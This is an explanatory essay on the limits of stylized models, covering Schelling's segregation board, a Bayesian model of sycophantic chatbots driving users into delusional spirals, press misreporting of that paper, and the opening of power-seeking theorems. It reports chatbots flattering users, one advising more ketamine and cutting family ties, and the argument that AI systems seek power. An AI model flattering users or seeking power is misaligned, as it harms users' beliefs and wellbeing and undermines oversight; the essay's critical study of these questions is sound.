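# What Stylized Formal Models in AI Safety Can and Cannot Establish

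## What a stylized model is and what kinds of conclusion it can support

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence often use *stylized models*, or toy models. A stylized model is a very simple, heavily idealized mathematical description used to learn something about a real system, called the model's *target*. One might contain a single chatbot user who reasons perfectly, another a machine that always takes the best available action, and another two companies racing to build the same product. An *idealization* is an assumption that the modeler knows to be false of the target but makes anyway to keep the model simple, for instance that people never make mistakes or that moving house costs nothing. Such a model produces a *conditional result*, a conclusion of the form "if these assumptions hold, then this follows", though public accounts often leave out the assumptions.

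Toy models are common in physics, biology and economics, and most of the arguments about what people can learn from them took place in those fields, well before anyone applied them to AI. A model of segregated neighborhoods has been a test case in many of those arguments.

### Schelling's checkerboard

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how much racial separation could come from people's individual choices, with nobody organizing it. He scattered 138 pieces of two kinds at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Each piece stands for a person, whose neighborhood is the eight surrounding squares. Everyone wants at least half of their neighbors to be of their own kind, and anyone whose neighborhood falls short moves to the nearest empty square that meets this demand. Each move can make old or new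 neighbors want to move too, so people keep moving until everyone is satisfied.

At the start, on average, 53% of one kind's neighbors and 46% of the other's were like themselves, and 43 of the 138 pieces were discontent. In one run, those averages had risen to about 83% and 80% by the time the pieces stopped moving, and the share of pieces with no neighbor of the other kind had risen from about 10% to about 40%. When Schelling worked through the same starting board in a different order, that share reached two-thirds. Each piece wanted only half its neighbors to be like itself. An alternating pattern, like the colors of a checkerboard, would have given every piece exactly that, but the moves don't lead to that pattern.

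The size of the effect depends heavily on how many similar neighbors people want. When they want only about a third of their neighbors to be like themselves, like neighbors end up outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1, and the pattern is barely visible. When they want half, the ratio is four to one or more. Larger neighborhoods weaken the effect, at least when demands are moderate and the two groups are about equal in number. Schelling did all of this by hand, with no strict rule for the order of moves, and warned that the samples were too small for serious generalization.

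He claimed rather little about real cities. He deliberately left out organized exclusion, legal or illegal, and the economic sorting that separates rich from poor, and he conceded that his own subject might rank third behind those two as a social concern. Measurements taken on the board, he wrote, were "unlikely to have any quantitative analogue" in the real world, but he thought some of the comparisons might carry over, such as the effect of making a minority smaller.

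The most useful lesson is probably that quite different motives can produce much the same map, so nobody can infer the motives from the map. In a further run, the rule required each piece to have three neighbors of its own kind and ignored how many of the other kind lived nearby. The final pattern was about as divided as before, with 38% of pieces having no unlike neighbor. A segregated city therefore proves neither widespread hostility nor mild preferences. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful and adds that it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America actually arose. That second remark is a claim about history, which work on the board could not confirm or refute.

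### What a proof settles

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden writes out the checkerboard result with all its conditions: if people lived in checkerboard cities, if they came in just two colors, if they were content once a third of their neighbors matched them, and if the model's other conditions held, then cities would be segregated. He remarks that this statement is "a theorem" and "not an empirical claim at all."

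A proof is valid when no situation could make its assumptions true and its conclusion false. Referees or proof-checking software can remove all doubt about that step. They leave the truth of the assumptions exactly where it was. If one of the assumptions fails in the target, the conclusion may still be true there, but the proof has stopped being a reason to believe it. The logic also runs backwards, which makes even a disappointing theorem useful. Suppose the conclusion turns out false of some real system. Then at least one of the assumptions must be false of that system too, and anyone who wants to know why has a finite list to search. (A simulation like Schelling's is in the same position, except that it covers only the cases someone ran.)

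### A ladder of conclusions

People draw conclusions of very different strength from the same conditional result. The table orders these conclusions roughly by how much support they need from outside the model.

| Conclusion | Checkerboard version | What it needs besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to a universal claim | Segregation does not *have* to come from strong prejudice | Nothing, if people defended the universal claim as a matter of plain logic |
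| Possibility claim: something can happen in at least one setting | Mild preferences can segregate a real town | Evidence that some real setting comes close enough to the assumptions |
| Mechanism claim: a particular cause can produce a particular effect by particular steps | Each departure tips the balance for those who stay, so mild preferences snowball | Evidence that the cause exists in the target and that the steps occur |
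| Bound: a quantity cannot go above or below some value | Once everyone is content, nobody has less than half like neighbors | Evidence that the assumptions behind the bound hold in every case it covers |
| Frequency or probability | Most towns with mild preferences become segregated | A fair sample of real cases, or a defensible way of weighting them |
| Forecast | This town will be segregated in twenty years | Present conditions, the speed of the process, and grounds for thinking nothing else will interfere |

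The bottom rung needs a qualification, because a *universal claim* is about all, or nearly all, real cases, and an imaginary board is not a real case. The board can still refute the argument that things could not be otherwise. Sugden quotes a later book in which Schelling says that a simple demonstration can discredit propositions that begin "It stands to reason that", because although they may be true, they do not exactly stand to reason. Crude assumptions are not a defect for this purpose. The biologist Richard Levins observes in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that modelers quite properly ignore factors they know to be operating when the task is to show that a common-sense expectation need not hold.

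A claim about mechanism needs further evidence, which has to come from the real system being modeled. To show that mild preferences segregated Chicago, a researcher would want surveys of what residents preferred, records of why they moved, and some evidence that a neighborhood's changing mix prompted later departures. Even then, the mechanism might account for only a small part of the segregation, and showing that it caused most of it would be much harder than showing that it operated at all.

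Bounds are a partial exception to the order of the ladder, because some of them hold in the real world exactly as stated. In an example from Schelling, black patients fill one-sixth of the beds in a hospital with four beds to a room. At least 40% of the white patients must then be in all-white rooms, whatever anyone intended. If the hospital has 120 full beds in 30 rooms, its 20 black patients can be in at most 20 of the rooms, so at least 10 rooms, with 40 of the 100 white patients, have no black patient. Real hospitals can satisfy every assumption in this argument, and the conclusion holds for any that do. We can draw conclusions about a real system from a bound that rests on idealizations only if the false assumptions err in a known direction.

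Frequencies cause the most confusion, because a model can produce percentages of its own. If 90 of 100 randomly filled boards ended up segregated, that would be a fact about randomly filled boards, and no town began as one. To turn it into a probability for towns, someone would have to show that towns resemble a random draw of boards in the respects that matter. A forecast would also need a time scale, which the model lacks because the number of moves before a board settles does not translate into years.

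### How false assumptions can teach us anything

The assumptions of a toy model, taken together, are false of its target. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) argue in *Understanding (With) Toy Models* that the point of such models is nonetheless to give individual scientists understanding. Some toy models are embedded in a well-confirmed theory, as a model of a single planet circling the sun is embedded in Newtonian mechanics, and these can help a scientist understand how things actually are. Others are autonomous, with no such theory behind them, and often help a scientist understand only how something could come about.

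A good background theory lets scientists check their simplifications. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, in *Robustness Analysis* (2005), points out that a physicist can use fundamental theory to estimate how much distortion each idealization introduces, while a population biologist usually cannot. AI researchers are mostly in the biologist's position. They take their mathematics from probability theory and game theory, but they have no well-confirmed theory for estimating how far a trained AI system will depart from an ideal reasoner or a perfect optimizer.

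Sugden thinks autonomous models can do more than illustrate possibilities. He regards the checkerboard as an invented city rather than a simplified real one, since it is hard to see what one could remove from a real city such as Norwich to get a checkerboard. He thinks we can learn about real cities from it in much the same way as we learn about one real city from another. Having seen segregated housing in Baltimore and Philadelphia, we expect it in Cleveland because we suppose that similar forces are at work there. An invented city can support the same kind of inference if it is credible, which for Sugden means that its assumptions fit together naturally and agree with what we know about causes in the real world. He compares such a model to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but could have existed.

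Sugden's account describes well how people use models, but it is weaker as a justification, and he admits that he cannot give anything close to a complete account of credibility. A credible model may still be unrepresentative, just as a convincing novel may describe a very unusual family. One of the inferences he considers goes from an effect seen in the world back to the cause that produces it in the model, and Schelling's runs with different motives make that inference unsafe. Sugden also goes further than the 1971 results allow. He writes that segregation appears at any level of demand for like neighbors, and that the model gives some reason to think its extent does not vary with the strength of people's preferences. He was working from Schelling's later book and his own computer runs, but in the 1971 paper segregation is slight at a demand of one-third and rises steeply between about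 35% and 50%.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright raises a different worry, about the structure modelers add to derive a result. A physicist who ignores friction can still use general laws to work out what happens next. Economists have few such laws, so to derive anything they must add structure, such as a fixed number of types of people, a grid, or a rule about who moves when. The result may then depend on that structure, and the cause the model was supposed to isolate may act quite differently in other surroundings. It is fair to ask whether the checkerboard result depends in this way on the free moves, the fixed supply of empty squares and the single motive.

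An obvious remedy is to change the model's structure and see whether the result still holds, which modelers call a *robustness check*. Levins gave the classic defense of it in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Since every model contains artificial assumptions, he proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological core but simplify it differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that a result the models agree on probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

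His example of a failure shows that a small change to a model can reverse its conclusion. In the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, *x* is the size of the population, *r* its intrinsic growth rate and *K* the number the environment can carry. The equation can be used to derive that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population, because a high *r* also makes the population fall faster whenever it exceeds *K*. Subtracting a term *px* accounts for deaths from outside predators. If *K* is constant and *r* is larger than *p*, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), so a higher growth rate leads to a larger population.

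Weisberg describes a more robust result. In the simplest model of predators and prey, the average number of predators divided by the average number of prey equals rb/m, where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators, and *b* is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the ratio of predators to prey falls. This still holds when the modeler caps the number of prey or limits how much each predator can eat. The simplest model also predicts that both populations will cycle forever at a constant amplitude, but that no longer follows once the number of prey is capped.

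In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), Orzack and Sober objected that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If we know that at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. But if we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing. Modelers turn to robustness checks, which look for such agreement, when all their models are idealized, so the checks seem to fail in the cases where modelers need them.

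Levins replied that models are partly true and partly false. A set of models may share a core C but differ in their simplifications, V1, V2 and so on. If C combined with any one of these simplifications implies the result, and the list covers every admissible alternative, then C alone implies the result. In practice the list is never complete, but the inference becomes safer as the list covers more alternatives.

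Both sides are partly right, and they are largely answering different questions. Levins is right that varying the simplifications shows which assumptions a result depends on. But this establishes only that the result follows if the models' shared core holds. Weisberg, who defends robustness analysis, accepts this and adds that to explain or predict anything real, we must also know that the core is present in the target and that no other cause is overriding it. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a paper in the philosophy of science, points out that a result can survive every change to the secondary assumptions and still be false, because a false component common to all the models produces it. Philosophers still disagree about whether robustness can confirm a model's conclusion. Harris, in *The Epistemic Value of Independent Lies*, counts Weisberg among those who think it can and Cartwright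 among those who reject that view.

Changing the order of moves on the checkerboard alters the particular pattern but hardly changes its character, which is useful to know. However, in all those versions, everyone can afford every empty square and no landlord turns anyone away. We would learn nothing from ten more such boards about a city where neither assumption holds.

### Two tools for the models that follow

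In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, a *dominant strategy* is an option that serves a player at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other players do. If each of two shops earns more by cutting its prices, whether or not its rival does the same, then cutting is dominant for both, even if both would earn more when neither cuts than when both do.

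In models of belief, the rule for updating on evidence is simplest in terms of odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, a driver might put the odds that the car's brakes are worn at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. If worn brakes squeal at 60% of stops and good brakes at 20%, the likelihood ratio for a squeal is 3. One squeal moves the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. A second, independent squeal moves them to 9 to 4, or about 69%.

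An *ideal Bayesian* is an imagined reasoner who always updates in exactly this way, given their model of how the evidence arises. The result depends on that model. If all brakes squeal equally often on a damp morning, the true likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 1 to 4. A driver who hasn't thought of the damp has a *misspecified model*, one that leaves out how the evidence is really produced. That driver can do the arithmetic perfectly after every squeal and still end up nearly certain that sound brakes are worn.

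## A Bayesian model of flattering chatbots and the claim that ChatGPT makes users delusional

In *delusional spiraling*, which the press often calls AI psychosis, long conversations with a chatbot leave someone highly confident of an outlandish belief. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, and reports have linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

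Many people blame *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user's stated opinion. Developers train chatbots partly on users' feedback, and users tend to reward answers they agree with. In February 2026, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues turned this explanation into a stylized model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The model's user is an ideal Bayesian who, like the driver with the squealing brakes, updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. By early April, posts and newsletters were claiming that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where three of the four researchers work, had proved that ChatGPT makes people delusional.

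### One round of conversation

The user in the model wants to know a single fact, H, which has only two possible values. In the paper's example, vaccines are either safe (H = 1) or dangerous (H = 0), and in every simulation the truth is that they are safe. A conversation is a series of rounds, each with four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, picking it at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who thinks it 70% likely that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
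2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence, which might be two of the day's headlines. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence, truthfully or otherwise.
4. The user updates their belief on the report, and the next round begins.

In a fraction π of rounds, the bot is sycophantic and reports whatever will most raise the user's confidence in the opinion they have just stated. In the remaining rounds, it is impartial. It picks one of its two pieces of evidence at random and reports it honestly. The bot flatters users who say vaccines are safe in the same way as users who say vaccines are dangerous, so it has no goal of promoting either view.

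Chandra and colleagues modeled two versions of the sycophantic bot. The hallucinating bot can make up evidence, while the factual bot has to choose between the two true pieces of evidence it has drawn. The factual bot represents a chatbot that looks up its claims and cites sources but is still sycophantic.

The model also has two versions of the user. The naive user is certain that the bot is impartial. The informed user knows exactly how the bot chooses its flattery but not how often it flatters. This user initially treats every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and learns about π and H together from the bot's messages.

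Every user started at 50% confidence in the falsehood and talked for 100 rounds. The researchers varied π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each value. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the falsehood, even if the user later recovered. They describe these settings as arbitrary but plausible.

### Twelve messages

A message that points to danger is 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5 times as probable if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. Each misleading message therefore multiplies the naive user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5, and each accurate message divides them by 1.5. From given starting odds, the user's belief depends only on the surplus of misleading messages over accurate ones. Starting from even odds, a surplus of 11 gives odds of about 86 to 1, or 98.9%, just short of the threshold. A surplus of 12 gives about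 130 to 1, or 99.2%, which is above it.

An honest bot rarely builds up such a surplus, because only 40% of its messages mislead. With the hallucinating bot, the probability that the next message misleads is πb + 0.4(1 − π), where *b* is the user's current belief in the falsehood. At π = 0.8, that is 16% for a user at b = 0.1, 48% at b = 0.5 and 80% at b = 0.9. A few unlucky messages at the start therefore make further misleading messages more likely, and a few lucky ones make them less likely.

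The formula also gives a tipping point at *b* = 0.4 + 0.1/π, above which misleading messages become more common than accurate ones. This point is 60% at π = 0.5 and 52.5% at π = 0.8. If π is below one-sixth, there is no tipping point, and flattery can only weaken the evidence's pull towards the truth. In ten conversations that Chandra and colleagues plot for π = 0.8, some users quickly become sure of the truth, while others become sure of the falsehood.

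At π = 1, the messages carry no information about vaccines. The user's first few statements, which are as random as coin tosses, determine which way the conversation goes, and half of all users end up deluded, the highest rate in the paper. Solving the model's equations for π = 0.5 gives a rate of about 31%.

To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood alone, the researchers ran a third bot that makes up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. By the same equations, this bot deludes about 23% of users at π = 1, but the sycophantic bot deluded significantly more at every π above zero. Within the model, this comparison is good evidence that flattery causes additional delusion, since the two bots differ only in whether they respond to what the user has said.

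A factual bot is more constrained. If the user states the falsehood, the bot can support it unless both pieces of evidence point to the truth, so it misleads 64% of the time. If the user states the truth, the bot misleads only when both pieces point the wrong way, which happens 16% of the time. For a user at 50%, these average to 40%, the same rate as for an honest bot. The bot's selectiveness starts to hurt only when chance has pushed the user towards the falsehood, and even at π = 1 it deludes only about 15% of naive users.

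| User | Sycophantic bot | How the rate of catastrophic spirals changes | Significantly above an impartial bot at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Hallucinating | Climbs to 50% at π = 1 | Every π from 0.1 up |
| Naive | Factual | Climbs more slowly | Every π from 0.1 up |
| Informed | Hallucinating | Stays below about 1.5% and declines from π = 0.6 | π from 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Informed | Factual | Rises with π but stays below about 1.5% | Every π from 0.2 up |

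Informing users makes a clearly larger difference. Informed users learn roughly how sycophantic their bot is. If it flatters most of the time, they stop listening and their belief stays near 50%. If it flatters less, they gradually learn the truth. Surprisingly, the table shows that the factual bot is more dangerous to informed users than the hallucinating one. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions.

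### A ceiling for users who understand the bot

The informed user's rates have to be low, and not just because of the settings chosen. A short argument that is not in the paper shows this using only standard probability theory.

When a message *m* arrives, the user multiplies their odds on the falsehood by P₀(m)/P₁(m), where P₀(m) is the probability of the message if the falsehood were true and P₁(m) is its probability given the truth. If the user's model of the bot is correct, messages arrive with the probabilities P₁(m), so the average multiplier is the sum, over all possible messages, of P₁(m) × P₀(m)/P₁(m). The P₁ terms cancel, leaving the sum of P₀(m), which is 1. The odds on the falsehood therefore stay the same on average, whatever the bot does.

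A gambler's money in a fair game behaves in the same way. Someone who starts with $1 and stops on reaching $99 has at most a 1 in 99 chance of getting there, because a higher chance would make the average outcome more than $1. Ville's inequality is the general version of this result. A belief of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so a user who starts at even odds has at most a 1 in 99 chance, about 1.01%, of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood.

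This ceiling holds for both factual and hallucinating bots, however long the conversation lasts and whatever strategy the bot uses. But the user must start at even odds and be right about how the bot picks its messages. The ceiling also limits only the average rate across values of π, weighted by how likely the user initially thought each value was. For the informed user, who starts with all values equally likely, the rate at one particular π can exceed 1.01% if lower rates at other values offset it. The ceiling is higher for lower confidence thresholds, rising to 1 in 9, or about 11%, for ever reaching 90% confidence in the falsehood.

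A naive user talking to a bot that really is impartial also meets these conditions. The chance of ever reaching a surplus of 12 misleading messages is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, and slightly less within 100 rounds. So even an ideal Bayesian with an honest informant is "vulnerable" in the paper's sense, by chance alone. Sycophancy raises the risk above that level, by a lot for naive users and a little for informed ones.

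The ceiling does not apply to naive users, because they are wrong about the bot. At π = 0.8, a naive user who is already 90% confident in the falsehood gets a misleading message 80% of the time. The average multiplier is then 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2/3, or about 1.33, whereas in a fair game it would be 1.

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to *Bayesian persuasion*, a result that Kamenica and Gentzkow published in 2011. A prosecutor who chooses what evidence to present can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose that 25 of 100 defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts anyone at least 50% likely to be guilty. If the judge knew all the facts, only the 25 guilty defendants would be convicted. The prosecutor instead commits to an investigation that incriminates all the guilty defendants and a third of the innocent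 ones, 50 people in all. Given this evidence, each of them is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 50.

Half of those convicted are guilty, as the judge expected, so the judge has made no mistake. The prosecutor gains so much only because the judge will convict at a 50% probability of guilt. If the judge required 99%, the same strategy would yield about one extra conviction for every 400 defendants. The comparison therefore supports the claim that knowing a persuader's strategy does not fully protect against it, but it also helps explain why a well-informed user so rarely becomes nearly certain of something false.

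### Who counts as ideal

The paper's title refers to ideal Bayesians, which many readers took to mean people who make no mistakes. The naive user does the arithmetic correctly but has a misspecified model, one that leaves out a relevant possibility. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the user "naïve" but rational.

The naive user makes the extreme mistake of giving no chance at all to the idea that the bot always flatters. Under Bayes' rule, no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. An impartial bot agrees with a stated opinion at most 60% of the time, so the chance that it agrees 20 times in a row is at most 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. After such a run, a user who had initially given just a 1 in 1,000 chance to the idea that the bot always flatters would be at least 96% sure of it.

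The paper's high rates come from a user who cannot become suspicious, while users who fully understand the bot have rates below about 1.5%. Real people are presumably somewhere in between, since many have heard that chatbots flatter but few could say how a chatbot selects what to tell them. The 1 in 99 ceiling therefore doesn't prove that a warning label would make people safe.

Chandra and colleagues go further and say their ideal Bayesians provide "a theoretical upper bound on the robustness we can expect from humans". They argue that if ideal reasoners are at risk, we shouldn't be surprised that people are too. That argument is reasonable, but the claim about an upper bound is wrong if robustness means avoiding catastrophic spirals. A person who ignores everything a chatbot says about vaccines will never spiral, and by that measure does better than any user in the paper. Bayesian updating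 is a good way to learn from evidence, which is a different goal from never becoming sure of something false.

Such a bound would also require the model's idealizations to all err in the same direction, and they don't. Perfect arithmetic makes the simulated user safer than a real one, but other assumptions make it less safe, since it has no doctor or friend to ask, cannot log off early, and never notices that the bot is repeating itself.

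The starting belief matters even more. A vaccine skeptic might begin at 50%, but hardly anyone would give those odds to being trapped in a false universe. The researchers report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers all the rates without changing the pattern between conditions, but this cannot hold for every starting belief. In the hallucinating bot's formula, flattery changes the chance of a misleading message by π(b − 0.4), where b is the user's belief in the falsehood. When b is below 40%, flattery makes misleading messages less likely, because the user mostly states the truth and the bot mostly agrees.

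Constant flattery protects a naive user who starts at 1%. Reaching the threshold takes a surplus of 23 misleading messages, and the chance of that ever happening is about 1 in 11,000 with an impartial bot but less than one in a billion with a bot that always flatters.

This odd result depends on the rule that users state opinions in proportion to how much they believe them. But people may well keep asking a chatbot about one strange idea they can't stop thinking about. A user who did this with a bot that always agreed would go from 1% to 99% confidence in the idea in 23 messages. The popular account of delusional spiraling, in which a chatbot turns a small suspicion into a firm conviction, therefore depends on what people choose to bring up. In the published simulations, the user starts undecided and states opinions in proportion to belief.

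The model refutes, by counterexample, the idea that someone who becomes certain of a falsehood must have reasoned badly about the evidence. In their discussion, Chandra and colleagues go further and advise against thinking of delusional spiraling as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking. Their simulations can't establish that, because different causes can lead to the same outcome, as with Schelling's maps. Careful reasoning from a false assumption may explain some real cases, and poor reasoning, isolation or illness may explain others.

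### A billion users

Chandra and colleagues argue that even a rate of around 1%, as in the informed user's results, is large enough to worry about. They quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people."

Small risks can matter a great deal with this many users, so the low rates are no reason to dismiss the problem. But multiplying a simulated rate by the number of users doesn't give the number of victims. With the naive user's rate for a perfectly honest bot, that method would imply that an honest ChatGPT deludes several million people out of a billion. The simulated rates apply to conversations in which an undecided person spends 100 rounds on one question and consults nothing else. To make an estimate for real users, we would need to know what share of them have conversations like that and how their beliefs change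 when they do.

The value of π is uncertain too. The researchers cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in leading chatbots, and they call this range an order-of-magnitude estimate. But a chatbot that gives in to a user on half of a set of test questions does not necessarily choose the claim that will most strengthen the user's belief in half of its replies. Chatbots also differ. A researcher who tested several of them with a simulated delusional user told 404 Media that some companies, notably Anthropic and OpenAI, had put real effort into reducing such harms.

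### How the result spread

The paper appeared on February 22, 2026. On April 1, Blockchain.News' *AI Chatbots and Delusional Spirals* (2026) described a popular X thread in which a user named Nav Toor presented the paper as mathematical proof that ChatGPT induces delusional spiraling. The article also described a response from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI. In the article's paraphrase, the work is a stylized model and doesn't prove what anyone designed ChatGPT to do, and the thread mixed complex mental health issues with weak evidence. The paraphrase doesn't make clear which of these points were Mollick's own.

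The objection about design is correct. The paper doesn't address OpenAI's intentions, and it describes sycophancy as emerging from training on users' feedback. It also contains no theorem about ChatGPT. Its results come from simulations that didn't include any commercial chatbot.

The next day, the newsletter writer Dominguez (2026) wrote in *MIT Proved ChatGPT Is Designed to Make You Delusional* that a perfectly rational person had ended up delusional "every time the model ran." At the paper's most extreme setting, half of the simulated users became delusional and the other half became sure of the truth. Dominguez also credited the work to MIT and Berkeley, omitting the University of Washington, where the fourth researcher works. The news app Inshorts ran the headline *MIT researchers prove AI chatbots like ChatGPT can send users in a "delusional spiral"* the same day, and the item below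 it also named Gemini and Grok.

More careful outlets also used the word "prove" loosely. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes the simulations accurately, but the biggest caveat, that real users are likely to behave very differently, appears only in the last paragraph. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University blog post, called the paper "a formal mathematical proof". The newsletter Ninzaverse wrote that the study "mathematically proves" that chatbots can encourage even logical people to become delusional, then immediately explained that the study had not experimented on ChatGPT users or proved that anyone would become psychotic.

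Some coverage treated the simulated agent as a real person. The headline of Blaze Media's *A new study reveals why chatbots can drive even smart, sane people* (2026) ended with the word "crazy." *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), presents the MIT simulations alongside a Stanford study as evidence of harm that had already occurred.

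Other outlets reported the same paper without these problems. Despite the alarming headline of BeInCrypto's *New MIT Study Warns AI Chatbots Can Make Users Delusional*, Shahid (2026) wrote in the third paragraph that the study "did not test real users." The Indian news site ThePrint went further, stating in the subheading of *Your AI chatbot keeps agreeing with you* that the researchers had used mathematical modeling and computer simulations.

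The errors continued as the year went on. In August, PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* gave a detailed and mostly accurate account, but its headline reported the result from the most extreme setting. The headline did include the words "always" and "simulated."

In October, the Taiwanese article *2026迎合的算法AI如何將理性人推入妄想螺旋* (張, 2026) stated that at π = 0.8 users would very probably reach 99% false confidence within 10 rounds. Ten misleading messages in a row take a naive user only to 98.3%, and no simulated user could have reached 99% in fewer than 12 rounds. In November, the Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo published *Pesquisa do MIT explica psicose por inteligência artificial e riscos de chatbots* (Mafra, 2026), whose summary said the study shows how flattery can induce real psychotic episodes.

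### What studies of people add

Much of this coverage paired the simulations with *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study by Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues at Stanford, published in Science in March 2026. UNU presented the two as making the same argument, and The Decoder wrote that the study backs up the simulations.

Unlike the modelers, Cheng and colleagues tested real chatbots and measured effects on real people. According to Dominguez, whose figures come from the article's charts, they gave 11 AI models almost 12,000 questions about personal and social matters. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, chosen because the forum's readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong. The models took the poster's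 side in 51% of these posts.

The team then ran two experiments with about 800 participants each. In one, people talked to the AI about a conflict, and those who got a sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% less in the wrong and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In the other, these effects were 62% and 28%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI slightly more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

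These results are good evidence for two links in the causal story, that widely used chatbots flatter people and that flattery can change what people think of their own conduct. People also wanted to return to a flattering AI, which supports the idea that user feedback rewards sycophancy. But Cheng and colleagues measured judgments about personal quarrels, which often have no single correct answer. They didn't measure whether anyone became nearly certain of a false claim about the world, or follow a belief through a hundred rounds to see whether it reinforced itself. Their article therefore doesn't confirm the Bayesian model, because it doesn't show that flattery influences people by the model's steps.

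Another Stanford group, Moore and colleagues, has studied actual spirals. They analyzed more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking, in work described in Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*. The chatbots were sycophantic in over 70% of their messages. A further analysis of similar logs found that a model in which user and chatbot influence each other fits much better than one in which the user is the main driver, as we would expect from a feedback loop.

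Everyone in the logs had already spiraled, so the logs can't show how common spirals are or whether flattery caused these ones. If chatbots flatter nearly everyone, they would have flattered these 19 people whether or not flattery did the damage. Testing whether it did would take a comparison with similar people who talked to similar chatbots for just as long and came to no harm.

The evidence on whether warnings help people is mixed. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some participants who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more skeptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. Torres and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that he had made a major mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral. An informed user in the model would have discounted the flattery as soon as it became apparent,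 so the model does not capture how these two men reacted. Measuring a warning's effect on ordinary users would require giving it to a random half of them and comparing their beliefs with those of the rest.

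## Theorems about power-seeking and the claim that AI will seek power

Unlike the model of flattering chatbots, which idealizes the person in the conversation, theorems about power-seeking idealize the machine. They grew out of an informal argument that the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro published in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. They argued that money, information and survival help with almost any goal, so an intelligent machine will probably pursue them whatever its final goal. This idea is usually called *instrumental convergence*, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means. Skeptics replied that a machine need not have the instincts that make humans compete for power.

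In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to clarify this dispute with mathematics.

### States, rewards and power

The theorems use a *Markov decision process*, a model of choice in which an agent moves between states and each state carries a reward. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is one complete arrangement of the maze, the player and the ghosts. What happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Later rewards usually count for less. The agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a larger discounted total.

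A *reward function* lists the reward of each state. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and ask what happens as the reward function varies. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can get starting from *s*, and R(s) is the reward of *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent already has it. E is the average over the distribution of reward functions the modeler assumes, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals. For example, a hiker at a crossroads has more of it than a hiker at a dead end. The definition does not include power over other people.

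### Three endings

Suppose an agent can go left, to an end state A where it stays forever, or right, to a junction where it chooses between end states B and C. The agent is so patient that only the reward of its end state matters. Each end state's reward is an independent random draw from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The power of A is then 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power of the junction is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3. If the right-hand path led to *n* end states, the probability would be n/(n + 1).

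If a designer instead picks the rewards and gives the highest to A, going right is never optimal, even though the environment is the same. The two-thirds figure depended on drawing the rewards at random.

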